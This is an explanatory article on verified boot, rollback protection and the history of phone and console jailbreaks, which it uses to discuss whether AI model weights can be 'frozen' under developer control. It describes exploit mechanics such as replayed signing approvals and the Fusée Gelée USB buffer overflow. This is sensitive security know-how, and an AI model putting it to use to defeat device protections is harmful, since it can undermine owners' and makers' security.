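# Verified boot on phones and game consoles, its record of jailbreaks, and what it implies for freezing AI systems

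## What it means to lock a device against its owner

Verified boot (also called secure boot) is a start-up process in which a device checks that its maker has approved each piece of software before running it. Phone and console makers use it to keep criminals from tampering with their products. It also stops buyers from running software that the maker has not approved. Many buyers have wanted to run such software and have often succeeded, and the first iPhone is a well-documented early case.

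Apple put the iPhone on sale in the United States on 29 June 2007 with three restrictions. A new phone was unusable until its buyer took out a contract with the carrier AT&T, it made calls only on AT&T's network, and it offered no way to install programs from anyone but Apple. Four days later, on 3 July, the Norwegian software engineer Jon Lech Johansen announced a way around the contract requirement, according to *Hackers Close to Cracking iPhone* (Vaas, 2007). The Register (2007) reported the next day that his free software enabled the music player and Wi-Fi but not phone calls. On 19 July a hacker known as Nightwatch ran the first outside program on an iPhone, which did little more than display the words "Hello World" (Engadget, 2018).

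The tie to AT&T's network took longer to break. In Associated Press' *Hacker picks iPhone's lock* (2007), published on 24 August, the teenager George Hotz described using an iPhone on the rival network T-Mobile after about 500 hours of work with four online collaborators and a soldering iron. Sanglard, who followed these efforts and later reconstructed them, dates the complete instructions for a software-only method to 12 September. By then, eleven weeks after launch, an owner with no soldering skills could get around all three restrictions.

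Apple responded on 24 September by warning that its next update would probably leave phones with altered carrier settings "permanently inoperable" (quoted in Fortune, 2007). The update, version 1.1.1, arrived a few days later. It disabled those phones and erased virtually every unauthorised program, according to Fortune's *iPhone Apps Reinstated, iPod Touch Hacked* (2007). About ten days after that, the same loose group of programmers had up to 15 outside programs running again. They used a flaw in Apple's web browser that researchers had reported more than a year and a half earlier and other companies had long since fixed in their own products.

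### The basic terms

Firmware is the software that a maker stores in a device's chips to operate it. Makers and journalists also use the word loosely for all the system software in an update. When a device powers up, a small program called a bootloader loads and starts the next program. The sequence ends with the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls memory and what every program may do. Whoever controls the kernel can overrule nearly everything that runs on top of it.

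A device needs two cryptographic tools to check that software is approved. The first is a hash, a short number calculated from a file of any length. Changing one character of the file produces a completely different hash, and if the hash function is sound, nobody has a practical way to make a second file with the same hash.

A digital signature attaches a hash to a particular signer. The maker holds a pair of mathematically related keys: a secret signing key, which it guards, and a public key, which it builds into every device. If *m* is the software and *H* the hash function, the maker computes a signature

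*s* = Sign(secret key, *H*(*m*))

and ships *m* and *s* together. The device calculates *H*(*m*) afresh from the copy it has received, and runs that copy only if Verify(public key, *H*(*m*), *s*) comes out true. The US government standard for this technique, NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, lists two uses for it: detecting unauthorised changes and confirming the identity of the signer.

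Signature checking suits a device whose owner may be hostile, because the device needs only the public key to check a signature, while making one requires the secret key. An owner who opens the device and reads out the public key still can't sign software with it. But a valid signature is only evidence of where software came from, and the software may still have flaws. For example, Apple had signed the update that contained the 2007 browser flaw.

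An exploit is a way of using such a flaw to make a device do what its maker forbade. A jailbreak removes the maker's restrictions from a phone or console, usually using one or more exploits. The word has since gained a second, unrelated meaning, tricking a chatbot with a prompt. Sanglard traces the term to the iPhone's file-transfer program, which the phone confined to a single folder, an arrangement programmers call a jail. Hotz's work in August 2007 was not a jailbreak in this strict sense, because it freed the phone from a carrier but left Apple's control over programs in place.

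On Android phones, gaining full administrative control is usually called rooting. *The Android Platform Security Model* (Mayrhofer, Vander Stoep and colleagues, 2019), a description of Android's defences by Google engineers, defines rooting more exactly as modifying the system so that it can start programs outside the isolation that normally separates each program from the others and from the system.

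Jailbreaks also differ in whether they survive a restart. Many alter only the contents of the device's working memory. Switching the device off clears that memory, and verified boot loads the approved software at the next start. A jailbreak is tethered if the owner must then repeat the procedure from another device, usually a computer connected by cable. An untethered jailbreak survives restarts unaided, but it is harder to build because it has to get past or avoid the start-up checks every time the device turns on.

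A device maker can check the system at start-up, control which programs run afterwards, or do both. According to Sanglard, the first iPhone checked Apple's signature at most stages of its normal start-up, but its kernel did not check signatures on individual programs. Once the team had found a way to put Nightwatch's program on the phone, it therefore needed no signature from Apple. Apple probably added the check on individual programs in software version 1.1.1.

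### The remote attacker, the thief and the owner

A lock can be strong against one adversary and weak against another, so it matters whom the maker has in mind.

A remote attacker never touches the device and has to reach it through a network, or through a malicious program or file. The maker and the owner both want to keep this attacker out. The owner wants updates that fix security flaws, and wants the phone to refuse to start software that an intruder has altered.

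A thief has the device but not the passcode, and usually wants the data on that one phone. Mayrhofer and colleagues argue that phones need a different threat model from desktop computers because they get lost or stolen and because they routinely connect to untrusted networks. They include border officials among the people who may get hold of a phone, and allow for attackers with the resources of a state. Even a well-resourced thief who wants the data must avoid destroying the phone that holds it.

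The owner has none of these limits. An owner knows the passcode, can refuse updates, and can work on the device offline for years. They can open the case and attach instruments to the circuit board without alarming anyone. Since any unit of the same model will do, they can buy spares and destroy them one after another to learn how they work. Owners also share what they find, so nobody had to repeat Hotz's 500 hours of work. The instructions, published on a blog, took about two hours to follow.

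Microsoft designed its Xbox One console, on sale since late 2013, to resist attacks by its owner, whereas someone securing a PC can assume that the owner is the person to protect. Tony Chen of Microsoft described the design at a conference in 2019, and the firmware company 3mdeb summarised his talk in *Platform Security Summit 2019 impressions. Part 1* (2019). Microsoft trusted only the inside of the main processor, where the circuitry is too fine for an owner to alter at reasonable cost. It assumed that the owner could tamper with everything else, including the hard drive, the memory chips and every electrical contact on the outside of the processor.

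The Xbox's security design aimed to make modifying a console cost more than ten games, or about $600, so that a would-be pirate would do better to buy the games. It did not aim to make tampering impossible. Chen acknowledged that people with semiconductor laboratory equipment could go further, and described a group that bought several Xbox consoles and scraped a chip away layer by layer to expose its design.

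Chen (2019) reported in *Guarding Against Physical Attacks*, the abstract of another talk, that nobody had cracked the Xbox One for piracy or cheating in nearly six years, longer than any previous console except its contemporary, Sony's PlayStation 4. Its protection lasted about six more years. In March 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier relayed news in *Microsoft Xbox One Hacked* (2026) that a researcher named Gaasedelen had broken it by disturbing the processor's power supply, an attack that no software update can fix.

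In *Trusted Computing*, an essay for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Schoen (2003) objected to plans for PC hardware because they treated the owner as "just another attacker". Schoen did not object to hardware that tells owners when a virus has changed their software, but did object to remote attestation, in which a device's hardware sends a distant server a signed statement of what software it is running. The server can then refuse access to an owner who has changed that software on purpose. Schoen wanted a design in which the owner's wishes always prevailed, which would still protect against intruders without giving others this power over owners.

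Android's design falls between Schoen's position and Microsoft's. In the model that Mayrhofer and colleagues describe, an action needs the consent of the user, the program's developer and the platform, so the owner can block an action but cannot override the other two. Many Android phones nevertheless let the owner switch off the restriction on system software. Doing so erases all the data on the phone, so a thief who tries it gets none of it.

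### Why makers do it

Makers usually say they lock devices to keep users safe. In a letter of 17 October 2007, reproduced by the newsletter TidBITS in *Steve Jobs's iPhone SDK Letter* (2007), Apple's chief executive announced that outside developers would be able to write iPhone programs from February 2008. Jobs explained the delay by the need to protect users from viruses and attacks on their privacy, and praised Nokia for requiring programs on some new phones to carry a digital signature traceable to a known developer. Apple's position has changed little since. In its *iPhone User Guide* for iOS 27, the current version, Apple warns that jailbreaking removes layers of security and exposes the owner to spyware and theft of personal information. It adds that it may refuse to service a phone with unauthorised software on it.

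Console makers lock their devices mainly to prevent piracy. They sell consoles for less than it costs to build them and earn the money back on games, 3mdeb explains, so a console that plays copied games can lose its maker money on both the hardware and game sales. Chen called every console since the first Atari more or less an anti-piracy design, and added that owners had modified every one of them for piracy until the 2013 generation.

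Makers lock devices partly to control sales, the motive they advertise least. Apple had signed exclusive deals with AT&T in the United States and O2 in Britain, which the legal news service Out-Law called lucrative, and a phone that worked on any network undercut those deals. An eBay auction in August 2007 showed the money at stake, with bids for Hotz's unlocked iPhone, a $499 model, reaching $2,900.

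These motives are hard to separate in practice because one signature check can serve all of them. Jobs's concern about malicious software was reasonable, as later phone malware showed, but it does not explain why an iPhone could not make calls on T-Mobile. Motive also affects how much protection a maker will pay for. A company guarding game sales can tolerate a few determined hobbyists if breaking in stays too expensive or awkward for everyone else.

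### What a freeze would require

The same problem arises for artificial intelligence because a trained AI model is a file that can sit on anyone's machine. The model's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers produced by training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model or change its behaviour through further training, known as fine-tuning. A developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can correct or withdraw the model at any time. A developer that publishes the weights for download, or installs the model on customers' computers or phones, is in Microsoft's position with the Xbox, because the people who have its software may want to use it differently. Apple runs AI both on iPhones and on its own servers. ElcomSoft's *New Security Features and Low-Level Extraction of iOS 26* describes how iPhones send AI tasks to Apple's servers when the tasks need more computing power than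 the phone has.

To freeze a system, in the sense used from here on, is to ensure that in other people's hands it runs only in versions its developer currently approves. That involves three demands:

1. Approval: only approved software runs.
2. Withdrawal: the developer can later revoke an approved version.
3. Confinement: nobody can take the software away and run it elsewhere.

Verified boot enforces the requirement that software be approved before it runs. On an iPhone, each stage of start-up checks that Apple has signed the next, according to Apple's *Boot process for iPad and iPhone devices*.

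Withdrawing approval from an old version takes an extra measure, because its signature stays valid. An owner who could reinstall a version that Apple signed in 2007 could use every flaw found in it since. Makers therefore add rollback protection, which stops a device from running an older approved version. On Android, it ensures that devices update only to newer versions, according to the Android Open Source Project's *Verified Boot*. Rollback protection alone is a limited form of withdrawal, because an owner can keep running an old version by never installing the update and keeping the device offline.

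Verified boot does not provide confinement. Signing software doesn't hide it, so anyone can read it, copy it, and run it on a machine that does not check signatures. To prevent this, the maker has to encrypt the software and give the device a decryption key that it can use but its owner cannot read. Someone who obtains this key can read the maker's software but cannot approve new software, which requires the separate signing key. The decryption key is also harder to protect, because it has to be in every device sold, while the signing key can stay with the maker. According to Sanglard, Apple encrypted the iPhone's system files in 2007 but left a key to them in an unencrypted part of the same download, where the programmers found it.

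Better designs tie the key to both the hardware and the software. Schoen admired one such design, sealed storage, despite the objections to attestation. The computer generates the key when needed instead of storing it on the drive. The key is derived partly from the identity of the program requesting it and partly from the identity of the machine, so a copied file is useless on another computer and an altered program cannot open it. The Xbox One follows a similar principle. 3mdeb reports that each key is available only at the stage of start-up that needs it, and that games stay encrypted even in the console's memory chips.

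Confinement still depends on approval, because an owner who gets unapproved software running early enough in the start-up can have the device do the decrypting. The 2026 attack on the Xbox One exposed the console's encrypted games and firmware in this way. Owners have to modify each console separately to run unapproved software, but once one owner has decrypted a file, anyone can copy it.

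## How devices check their software and refuse older versions

A device cannot check the first program it runs, because no earlier program exists to do the checking. Makers therefore store that program where nobody, including themselves, can change it. When an iPhone powers up, its main processor immediately runs the boot ROM, a small program that Apple fixes in the silicon when it makes the chip. The boot ROM is called the root of trust because the phone relies on it without checking it. It contains the Apple public key on which the later checks depend.

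### An iPhone from power-on to apps

The boot ROM loads iBoot, Apple's bootloader, and runs it only if Apple has approved it. iBoot then does the same with the kernel. Phones with an A9 or earlier processor, such as the iPhone 6s, have one more small bootloader between the boot ROM and iBoot. Once the kernel is running, it checks the apps and the system volume, which is the part of the phone's storage that holds the operating system's files.

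| Software | What checks it | What it has to match | If the check fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boot ROM | Nothing | Nothing | Does not apply |
| iBoot | Boot ROM | Its hash in a list that Apple has signed | The phone stops and needs a computer to restore it |
| Kernel | iBoot | Its hash in the same list | The phone stops and needs a computer to restore it |
| System volume | Kernel, as it reads files | One hash in the same list that covers the whole volume | The kernel rejects the altered data |
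| Apps | Kernel | A signature that traces back to Apple | The app does not run |

The list in the table is called a manifest. *An analysis of iBoot's Image4 parser* (amarioguy, 2025), which reverse-engineers iBoot's code, reports that the manifest is the only thing in the start-up chain that Apple signs. The manifest contains the hash of each piece of start-up software and, since iOS 15, the hash that covers the system volume. It also contains conditions about the hardware, such as which chip it applies to.

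To check a file, iBoot copies it from storage into memory and works on the copy. If it checked the file in place, an owner with a doctored storage chip could supply the genuine file for the check and a different one afterward. Next, iBoot verifies the signature on the manifest. The signature comes with a chain of certificates, each a statement signed with one key that another key is genuine, and the chain must end at the Apple key the phone already trusts. iBoot then checks that the chip it is running on meets the manifest's conditions. Finally, it computes the file's hash and looks for the same value in the manifest.

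Most of this work happens only once each time the device starts. After accepting a manifest, each stage stores the manifest's hash in a register, a small storage slot inside the processor. If the next stage has the same manifest, it only needs to check the hash of the new file.

In any such scheme, the phone has to read the manifest before it can check whether the manifest is genuine. The code that reads it must therefore handle files that an attacker has malformed on purpose, and a mistake in that code could let the attacker in before the signature check finishes. amarioguy thought Apple's code for this was fairly strong, partly because the library that decodes the files is small and reads them in place in memory instead of copying their contents.

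When a check fails, startup stops and the phone enters either recovery mode or a more basic state called Device Firmware Upgrade mode, depending on which stage failed. In both cases the owner has to connect it to a computer by cable and restore it to factory settings. So someone who puts altered system files on an iPhone can get it working again only by installing software that Apple has approved.

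Other processors in the phone go through their own start-up checks. One handles the cellular connection. Another, the Secure Enclave, sits inside the main chip and protects the owner's encryption keys even if someone takes over the kernel. It has its own boot ROM, which checks the hash and signature of the Enclave's software. If the signature is wrong, nothing can use the Secure Enclave until the chip resets (Apple, 2024).

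In chips since the A13, which appeared in the iPhone 11, a component called the Boot Monitor also computes a hash of the software that the Enclave has loaded, and the Enclave uses that hash to produce certain encryption keys. Altered software would produce different keys and could not open data protected with the originals. Apple designed this to work even if an attacker has used a flaw in the Enclave's boot ROM to skip the signature check. The sealed storage that Schoen admired works on the same principle.

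Today's iPhone kernel, unlike the first iPhone's, runs only programs signed by Apple or by a developer with a certificate from Apple. It checks the code as a program loads, so changing an app after installation invalidates its signature. These checks depend on the kernel staying intact after start-up, and Apple's chips have separate memory protections to defend it.

### Approval for one phone at a time

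A single signature for each iOS release, valid on every phone, would be enough to keep out altered software. Apple began that way, amarioguy notes, but later switched to approving each installation separately. Anyone can download the installation files Apple now publishes, but they contain no approval, and a phone will not run them until Apple's server has signed a manifest for that phone.

The server needs three kinds of information, which Apple's *Secure software updates* lists:

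- the hashes of all the parts to be installed, *h*₁ to *h*ₙ
- the phone's Exclusive Chip Identification, or ECID, a number *E* that is unique to its processor
- a random number *r* that serves for this one request, known as a nonce

The server compares the hashes with those of the versions that Apple currently permits. If it finds a match, it returns an approval that amounts to

*A* = Sign(secret key, *H*(*h*₁, …, *h*ₙ, *E*, *H*(*r*)))

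During installation, the phone accepts the approval *A* only if the signature is valid, *E* is the phone's own number, and *r* is the number it has just generated. The hashes prevent anyone from swapping in altered software, and *E* prevents an owner from using an old approval copied from a friend's phone. Because *r* changes with each request, an approval saved last year does not work for an installation today, even on the same phone.

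The ECID is 64 bits long, and Apple does not consider it a secret. It doesn't need to be secret, because knowing another phone's ECID does not let someone sign anything.

This arrangement lets Apple withdraw a version for every iPhone by editing a list on its own server, without sending anything to the phones. But owners always need a connection to Apple to update, as Apple acknowledges, and they can install only what the server currently allows.

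During an ordinary restart, however, the phone checks its stored approval against the random number stored with it. This lets an iPhone start without a network connection, but it also means that an installed approval never expires.

### Android's signed hashes

Android runs on phones from many manufacturers, so Google publishes a common design that they can build into their own bootloaders. The Android Open Source Project's *Android Verified Boot 2.0* describes the current version. Android divides a phone's storage into partitions, which are separate areas for things such as the kernel, the system files and the manufacturer's additions. The phone's maker signs a small structure called vbmeta, which holds the expected hashes for these partitions. The bootloader contains the maker's public key, uses it to check vbmeta, and then relies on the hashes inside. Like Apple's manifest, vbmeta holds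 signed hashes, but it is identical on every phone of a given model and needs no server.

vbmeta can also delegate. Instead of a hash for some partition, it may contain another organisation's public key, and the phone will then accept whatever that organisation signs for that partition. A supplier can update its own part of the system in this way without asking the phone's maker to sign everything again. The maker can take the permission back by issuing a new vbmeta without the supplier's key.

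The kernel partition is small, and the phone reads it once per start. The bootloader loads all of it into memory, computes one hash, and compares that hash with the value in vbmeta. If the two differ, Android does not start.

This method does not suit the system partition, which can be several gigabytes. Reading all of it would delay every start, and the data would not fit in memory. The phone also reads most of the partition's files long after start-up, and someone could change them in storage after the check. Android therefore uses a part of the kernel called dm-verity to check each piece of the partition when the phone reads it.

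dm-verity relies on a hash tree. Take a partition of 4 GiB (4,294,967,296 bytes), divided into blocks of 4 KiB (4,096 bytes). That makes 1,048,576 data blocks. When preparing the software, the maker computes a 32-byte hash of each one. Since 4,096 ÷ 32 = 128, one block has room for 128 hashes, and the hashes of all the data blocks fill 8,192 further blocks. The maker then hashes those blocks in turn and repeats the process until a single block is left:

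1,048,576 → 8,192 → 64 → 1

A level with *N* blocks needs ⌈*N* / 128⌉ blocks above it, where the brackets mean rounding up. The hash of the top block is the root hash, the only value from the tree that has to be in vbmeta. The tree takes up 8,192 + 64 + 1 = 8,257 blocks, about 32 MiB, or 0.79% of the partition.

To read one data block, the phone computes the block's hash and compares it with the value stored in the level above. It then checks the block containing that value against the next level, and so on up to the root hash, which the maker has signed. This takes four hash calculations on a total of 16 KiB of data, instead of one on 4 GiB. It often takes fewer, because the phone can skip parts of the tree it has already checked.

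Changing one letter in a system file changes the hash of its data block. An attacker could store the new hash in the level above, but that would change the hash of the block that holds it. The same happens at every level up to the root hash, which the attacker cannot replace without the signing key. A plain list of all the hashes would give the same protection, but the phone would have to read and check the full 32 MiB list before it could trust any entry.

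The scheme works only for data that stays the same between updates, so it does not cover the owner's photos, messages and settings. Verified boot confirms that the system files are the maker's, but the software in those files then reads a lot of unsigned data.

According to the Android Open Source Project, an Android phone does not start if the bootloader finds that a check has failed. If dm-verity finds the problem later, the phone restarts immediately and shows a warning that its software is corrupt. The owner can choose to continue, and the phone then stays on, but any app that tries to read a damaged block gets an error. Restarting after every error would be stricter, but a single worn-out storage cell could then trap the phone in endless restarts. Staying on gives the owner a chance to rescue data or reinstall the system.

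On a phone whose owner has unlocked the bootloader, a failed check produces only a warning.

### What consoles add

Game consoles use the same kind of chain, from a boot ROM through signed bootloaders to a signed kernel. Their makers have usually added more layers to protect the games from the owner.

The first addition is encrypted firmware. Encryption hinders copying and makes it much harder to search the software for mistakes, because an owner who hasn't already broken into the console can read little of its code. Apple also used to encrypt most of the iPhone's system software, but largely stopped around iOS 10, in 2016. Its signatures protect the phone just as well when everyone can read the code.

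A second measure, giving each device its own key, limits the damage when a key leaks. If every console used the same decryption key, an owner who extracted it from one machine could publish it for use on all of them. Microsoft therefore gave each Xbox 360, launched in 2005, a different secret key inside its processor, and used it to protect the software and data stored on that console. A key extracted from one Xbox 360 worked only on that machine. Apple builds two kinds of key into its chips, one unique to each device and one shared by every device with the same model of chip. Software can use the hardware to encrypt or decrypt data with these keys, but cannot read them.

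A key unique to one console cannot protect a file that is distributed identically to millions of people, such as a game disc, because every console has to be able to read it. A maker can encrypt a download separately for each buyer, but the console still has to hold the game in readable form while someone plays it.

Some consoles also run a hypervisor, a layer above the kernel that limits what the kernel can do. On an ordinary computer, anyone who takes over the kernel can mark any part of memory as a program and run it. On the Xbox 360, the hypervisor allowed only signed code to run and blocked changes to that code in memory. An owner who found a flaw in a game, or even in the kernel, still needed a second flaw, in the hypervisor, to run unsigned code. The hypervisor was also much smaller than the kernel, so Microsoft had less code to get right. Recent iPhones contain a comparable layer,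 which stops a compromised kernel from running unsigned programs.

### Counting versions

Old versions with valid signatures endanger owners as well as makers. Android's documentation describes an intruder who has broken into a running phone but will lose control when it restarts. Before the restart, the intruder installs an older, properly signed version of Android that has a known fault. The phone restarts and approves the old version, and the intruder can then use the fault to keep control permanently and switch off updates.

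Android's defence is a number in vbmeta called the rollback index. The maker raises it when a new version fixes security flaws. The phone keeps its own record of the highest index it has accepted, and starts a version only if

rollback_index[*n*] ≥ stored_rollback_index[*n*] for every *n*

where *n* runs over the separately numbered parts of the system. The documentation gives the example of a phone with two copies of Android, one with the indexes 42 and 101 and the other with 43 and 103. After the phone has recorded 43 and 103, it will no longer start the first copy.

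Many phones keep two copies like this so that they can install an update in the background and fall back to the old version if the new one fails. The Android Open Source Project's *Boot flow* tells makers to raise the stored index only after the new version has started successfully, so the old version remains usable for a short time after an update. If the phone raised the index as soon as it installed a faulty update, it would have one version that did not work and another that it refused to start.

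The phone must keep the record in storage where it can detect tampering, or an intruder could reset the record to zero. The protection also depends on the maker remembering to raise the index. Android's standard build tools leave the index at zero unless the maker sets it, and a phone treats two versions with the same index as equally acceptable, however many flaws the newer one fixes.

Google made rollback protection compulsory for phones that launched with Android 9, in 2018. XDA Developers' *Android Oreo’s rollback protection required on phones launching with Android Pie* noted that the rule covers Android's own partitions, but that Google only recommends the protection for the firmware of parts such as the modem and the camera. Attackers have used flaws in that firmware too. A contributor to LineageOS, an independent version of Android, guessed that Google made this exception to spare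 smaller makers the cost of customising their earliest bootloaders.

Console makers have stored the count in the chip itself using fuses, which are microscopic switches that the chip can set once and never reset. On Nintendo's Switch, released in 2017, each version of the system software corresponds to a number of blown fuses, such as four for version 3.0.1 and five for version 4.0.0. When a console with four blown fuses first starts version 4.0.0, the bootloader blows a fifth. If the owner later reinstalls version 3.0.1, its bootloader detects the extra blown fuse and halts the console.

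An owner can't reset the fuse count by rewriting or replacing the storage, because the fuses are inside the processor. But the supply of fuses is limited, and Nintendo did not use one for every release. The expected count is two for all versions from 2.0.0 to 2.3.0. The comparison also depends on the software that makes it. An owner who can exploit the boot ROM gains control before the bootloader counts the fuses and can skip the count.

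### When Apple stops signing

Apple blocks old versions mainly by having its server stop signing them, instead of using a counter in the phone. The server keeps only a short list of permitted versions, according to Mendes (2026) in *iPhone users running iOS 27 can no longer downgrade to iOS 26*.

Apple can act quickly in this way and can also reverse its decisions, which Nintendo could not have done with fuses. In early July 2026, Apple stopped signing iOS 26.5 and 26.5.1 after releasing a critical security fix (Hall, 2026, *Apple stops signing iOS 26.5.1 after critical security fix release*). On 9 July, it withdrew several versions for older devices (Mendes, 2026, *Apple stops signing iOS versions for several older iPhones and iPads*), which it later restored.

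Apple introduced approvals tied to individual phones with the iPhone 3GS in June 2009, but in the first years they had a serious weakness because they did not contain a random number. An approval consisted of the hashes, the phone's ECID and Apple's signature, so an approval for a given phone and version would still work a year after Apple signed it.

Jay Freeman, who ran Cydia, the main source of programs for jailbroken iPhones, took advantage of this in the same year. While Apple was still signing a version, Freeman's server requested approvals for large numbers of phones, using only their ECIDs, and stored the answers. After Apple stopped signing that version, owners could have their computers contact Freeman's server instead of Apple's and receive the saved approval. The phone accepted it because the signature was real and both the version and the chip were the right ones. Presenting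 a genuine message a second time in this way is called a replay attack.

Apple added the random number in iOS 5, in October 2011. A phone now generates a new number for each installation and rejects any approval that does not contain it, so a stored approval fails. According to amarioguy, models before the iPhone 5s remained partly exposed because their boot ROM did not recognise the new type of approval. This left the check to software that loads later, which a boot ROM exploit could bypass.

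On newer phones, saved approvals no longer let most owners return to an older iOS version, but they remain somewhat useful to people who have already jailbroken their phones. These owners may be able to make the phone produce the same "random" number that a saved approval contains, which lets them reuse that approval to move between versions. Apple has made this less useful by requiring separate approvals, each with its own random number, for the Secure Enclave's software and, since iOS 16, for a component that delivers urgent security fixes. The owner would have to control all of these numbers or find an old iOS version that works with a newer release of the other components.

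### Going back from iOS 27

Owners of iPhones running iOS 27 could not return to iOS 26, according to two reports from September 2026. Apple released iOS 27 in the middle of that month and stopped signing iOS 26.6.2 a week later, on 21 September, according to MacRumors' *You Can No Longer Downgrade From iOS 27 to iOS 26* (2026). There was also an iOS 26.7, but Apple had published no file for a full installation of it, according to Levytam's *Apple Stops Signing iOS 26.6.2, Blocking Downgrades From iOS 27* (2026).

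Five days later, Wagener (2026) reported in *Apple*, on the German site Deskmodder, that users could go back from iOS 27 to iOS 26. Apple's server was still signing a release candidate of iOS 26.6.1, a near-final test build released shortly before the public version. Wagener used it to downgrade an iPhone 14 without a jailbreak or unofficial software. On 28 September, WinFuture's *Über Umwege* (2026) said the route was still open and warned that Apple could close it any day.

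So the earlier reports were right about the public releases but drew the wrong conclusion. Apple had left one entry on its list, either by oversight or on purpose, and the phone correctly accepted what the server signed. Nobody had defeated the signature check or replayed an old approval. A system that depends on a list of approved versions will allow any version still on it, and test builds, regional variants and model-specific versions all make the list longer.

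The practical risk was modest. The procedure erased everything on the phone, so a thief who used it to get the owner's data would have destroyed that data. Backups from iOS 27 also generally do not work on iOS 26. But an owner who wanted to exploit a flaw that Apple had fixed since iOS 26.6.1 had at least an extra week to do so.

### Owners who never update

Rollback protection does not stop a device from running old software if its owner never updates it. Android's stored index rises only after a newer version has started. The Switch blows another fuse only when a newer version triggers it. Apple's server can block an installation, but a phone that already has iOS 26 can restart without the server's approval.

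A device that isn't updated becomes easier to jailbreak over time, because its flaws remain while knowledge of them grows. Each update helps reveal those flaws, since researchers can compare the new software with the old and see what the maker has repaired. Someone who wants to jailbreak a console can keep it offline until somebody publishes an exploit for the version it runs. Hobbyists also look for second-hand or unsold consoles that have never been updated.

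A maker could close the gap by putting an expiry date on each approval. The device would need a clock that the owner cannot set back and regular contact with the maker's server to renew the approval. A phone out of range for too long would stop working, possibly when its owner needed to call for help. If the server failed or the maker went out of business, every device would eventually stop. Phone and console makers have been unwilling to impose this on customers.

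Companies can also pressure owners to update by limiting what outdated devices can do. Console makers generally require current software for online play, and new games often need a recent version to run. On Android, an app can check with Google whether its phone is trustworthy. To pass the strictest version of this test, a phone needs a security update from the previous 12 months, according to the German interior ministry's *Mobile Device Vulnerability Management Concept*. A bank can use the test to turn away phones with outdated software.

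This only works on people who want something from a server, so someone who already has everything they need on the device, such as a collection of offline games, can ignore it.

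## Boot ROM flaws that no update can repair

The boot ROM cannot be changed, which protects it from tampering by intruders, thieves and owners but also makes any mistake in it permanent. MITRE's *Missing Ability to Patch ROM Code*, an entry in a public catalogue of design weaknesses, warns that nobody can fix a flaw in such code on systems already in use.

A boot ROM flaw also does more damage than one later in the chain, because someone who controls the boot ROM can skip the first check and load altered versions of everything that follows. Jailbreaks that run after a normal boot, such as Dopamine 3.0, depend on flaws that Apple can fix with an update.

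Designers reduce the risk by putting as little as possible in the boot ROM. The boot ROM in OpenTitan, an open-source design for security chips, does minimal set-up, checks the next program and jumps to it, according to the project's *Secure Boot*. The boot ROMs of phones and consoles usually also help recover a device that cannot start.

### Why the USB port is the way in

The boot ROM normally reads the next program from the device's storage. That storage is empty when the device is new, and a failed update can corrupt it, so the boot ROM can fall back to waiting for a computer to send it a program over USB. On iPhones, this fallback is called Device Firmware Upgrade (DFU) mode. Nvidia, which makes the Switch's processor, calls its version Recovery Mode. According to fail0verflow's *ShofEL2, a Tegra X1 and Nintendo Switch exploit*, Nvidia intended it for loading a device's first software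 and reviving broken units.

Both modes are supposed to run only signed programs, but the boot ROM has to receive a program before it can check the signature. To receive it, the boot ROM has to follow the USB standard, which requires a device to identify itself and answer status requests from any connected computer. The boot ROM therefore contains a fair amount of code that handles unchecked data from outside while no other software is running that could limit the damage from a flaw.

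Owners can also enter these modes whenever they like. By contrast, Zero Day Engineering's *iBoot Address Space* points out that some of the smaller bootloaders are hard for an attacker to reach. All four exploits in the table used USB, and none broke the cryptography.

| Exploit | Made public | Chips affected | Examples | First hardware without the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| limera1n | 9 October 2010 | Apple A4 and some earlier chips | iPhone 3GS, iPhone 4, first iPad | Apple A5 |
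| Fusée Gelée | 23 April 2018 | Nvidia Tegra X1 and some earlier chips | Nintendo Switch | Switches with a factory patch, by July 2018 |
| checkm8 | 27 September 2019 | Apple A5 to A11 | iPhone 4S to iPhone X | Apple A12 |
| usbliter8 | 18 June 2026 | Apple A12, A13, S4 and S5 | iPhone XS, XR and 11 | Apple A14 and S6 |

The three Apple exploits together cover the processor of every iPhone from the 3GS of 2009 to the iPhone 11 of 2019.

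### limera1n

George Hotz, who had unlocked the first iPhone from AT&T's network, told a French hacker conference in June 2010 that there was an unreleased boot ROM exploit for every iPhone, iPad and iPod touch, according to iClarified's *Geohot* (2010). That April, a programmer known as pod2g had written a program that sent an iPod touch every possible USB control message, and found two flaws. Further work of this kind produced an exploit called SHAtter for devices with Apple's A4 chip.

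The Chronic Dev Team planned to release a jailbreak using a flaw called SHAtter at 10:10:10 on 10 October 2010. Hotz released limera1n the day before, as Softpedia's *iPhone Boot ROM Exploits And Then There Were Two* (2010) reported. Some people suspected Hotz of stealing SHAtter, but limera1n used a different flaw. It worked on more models, so no public jailbreak used SHAtter. Apple removed the SHAtter flaw in its next chip, the A5, anyway, according to The iPhone Wiki.

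Hotz found the flaw by sending malformed USB messages until a device crashed. It can be exploited while a phone in DFU mode waits for its first program. Apparently, two operations happen in an order the programmers did not expect, and data overflows the memory set aside for it. prog.world's *iPhone 4 Exploit Part 1* reports that Hotz admitted he had no idea why the exploit worked, and that nobody else had fully explained it.

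limera1n on its own gave a tethered jailbreak, which other exploits could make untethered, as The iPhone Wiki's *limera1n Exploit* explains. It was convenient to build on. After the exploit had run, a phone would accept unsigned system software through an ordinary iTunes restore, according to Elcomsoft's *A12 usbliter8 BootROM sigpatches* (2026), a comparison of boot ROM exploits by a company that sells tools for extracting data from phones.

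### Fusée Gelée

At least two groups of hobbyists found the same flaw in Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch. Katherine Temkin of the group ReSwitched reported it to the companies concerned and planned to publish it on 15 June 2018, or sooner if anyone else did. The group fail0verflow had given Google 90 days' notice, ending on 25 April, because Android devices often use Tegra chips. Somebody else published the flaw two days before that deadline. fail0verflow considered the flaw so obvious that a release was inevitable.

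Temkin (2018), in *Vulnerability Disclosure*, traces the problem to the way the boot ROM answers a routine question. A computer can ask a USB device for its status, and in doing so it states the largest answer it will accept. If the computer requests *r* bytes and the device has *a* bytes to give, the device should copy

min(*r*, *a*)

bytes into the area of memory from which it sends answers. A status answer is two bytes long. For certain questions, however, Nvidia's code copied *r* bytes, and *r* can be as high as 65,535. The code did compare the requested length with the available length, but only after making the copy.

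The oversized copy ran past the end of that area and overwrote the stack, where a processor stores the address of the instruction to return to when it finishes a subroutine. Most of the extra bytes came from memory the attacker had just filled, because the boot ROM stores an incoming program before it checks the signature. The attacker could therefore replace the return addresses on the stack, and the processor would run the attacker's program when the subroutine finished.

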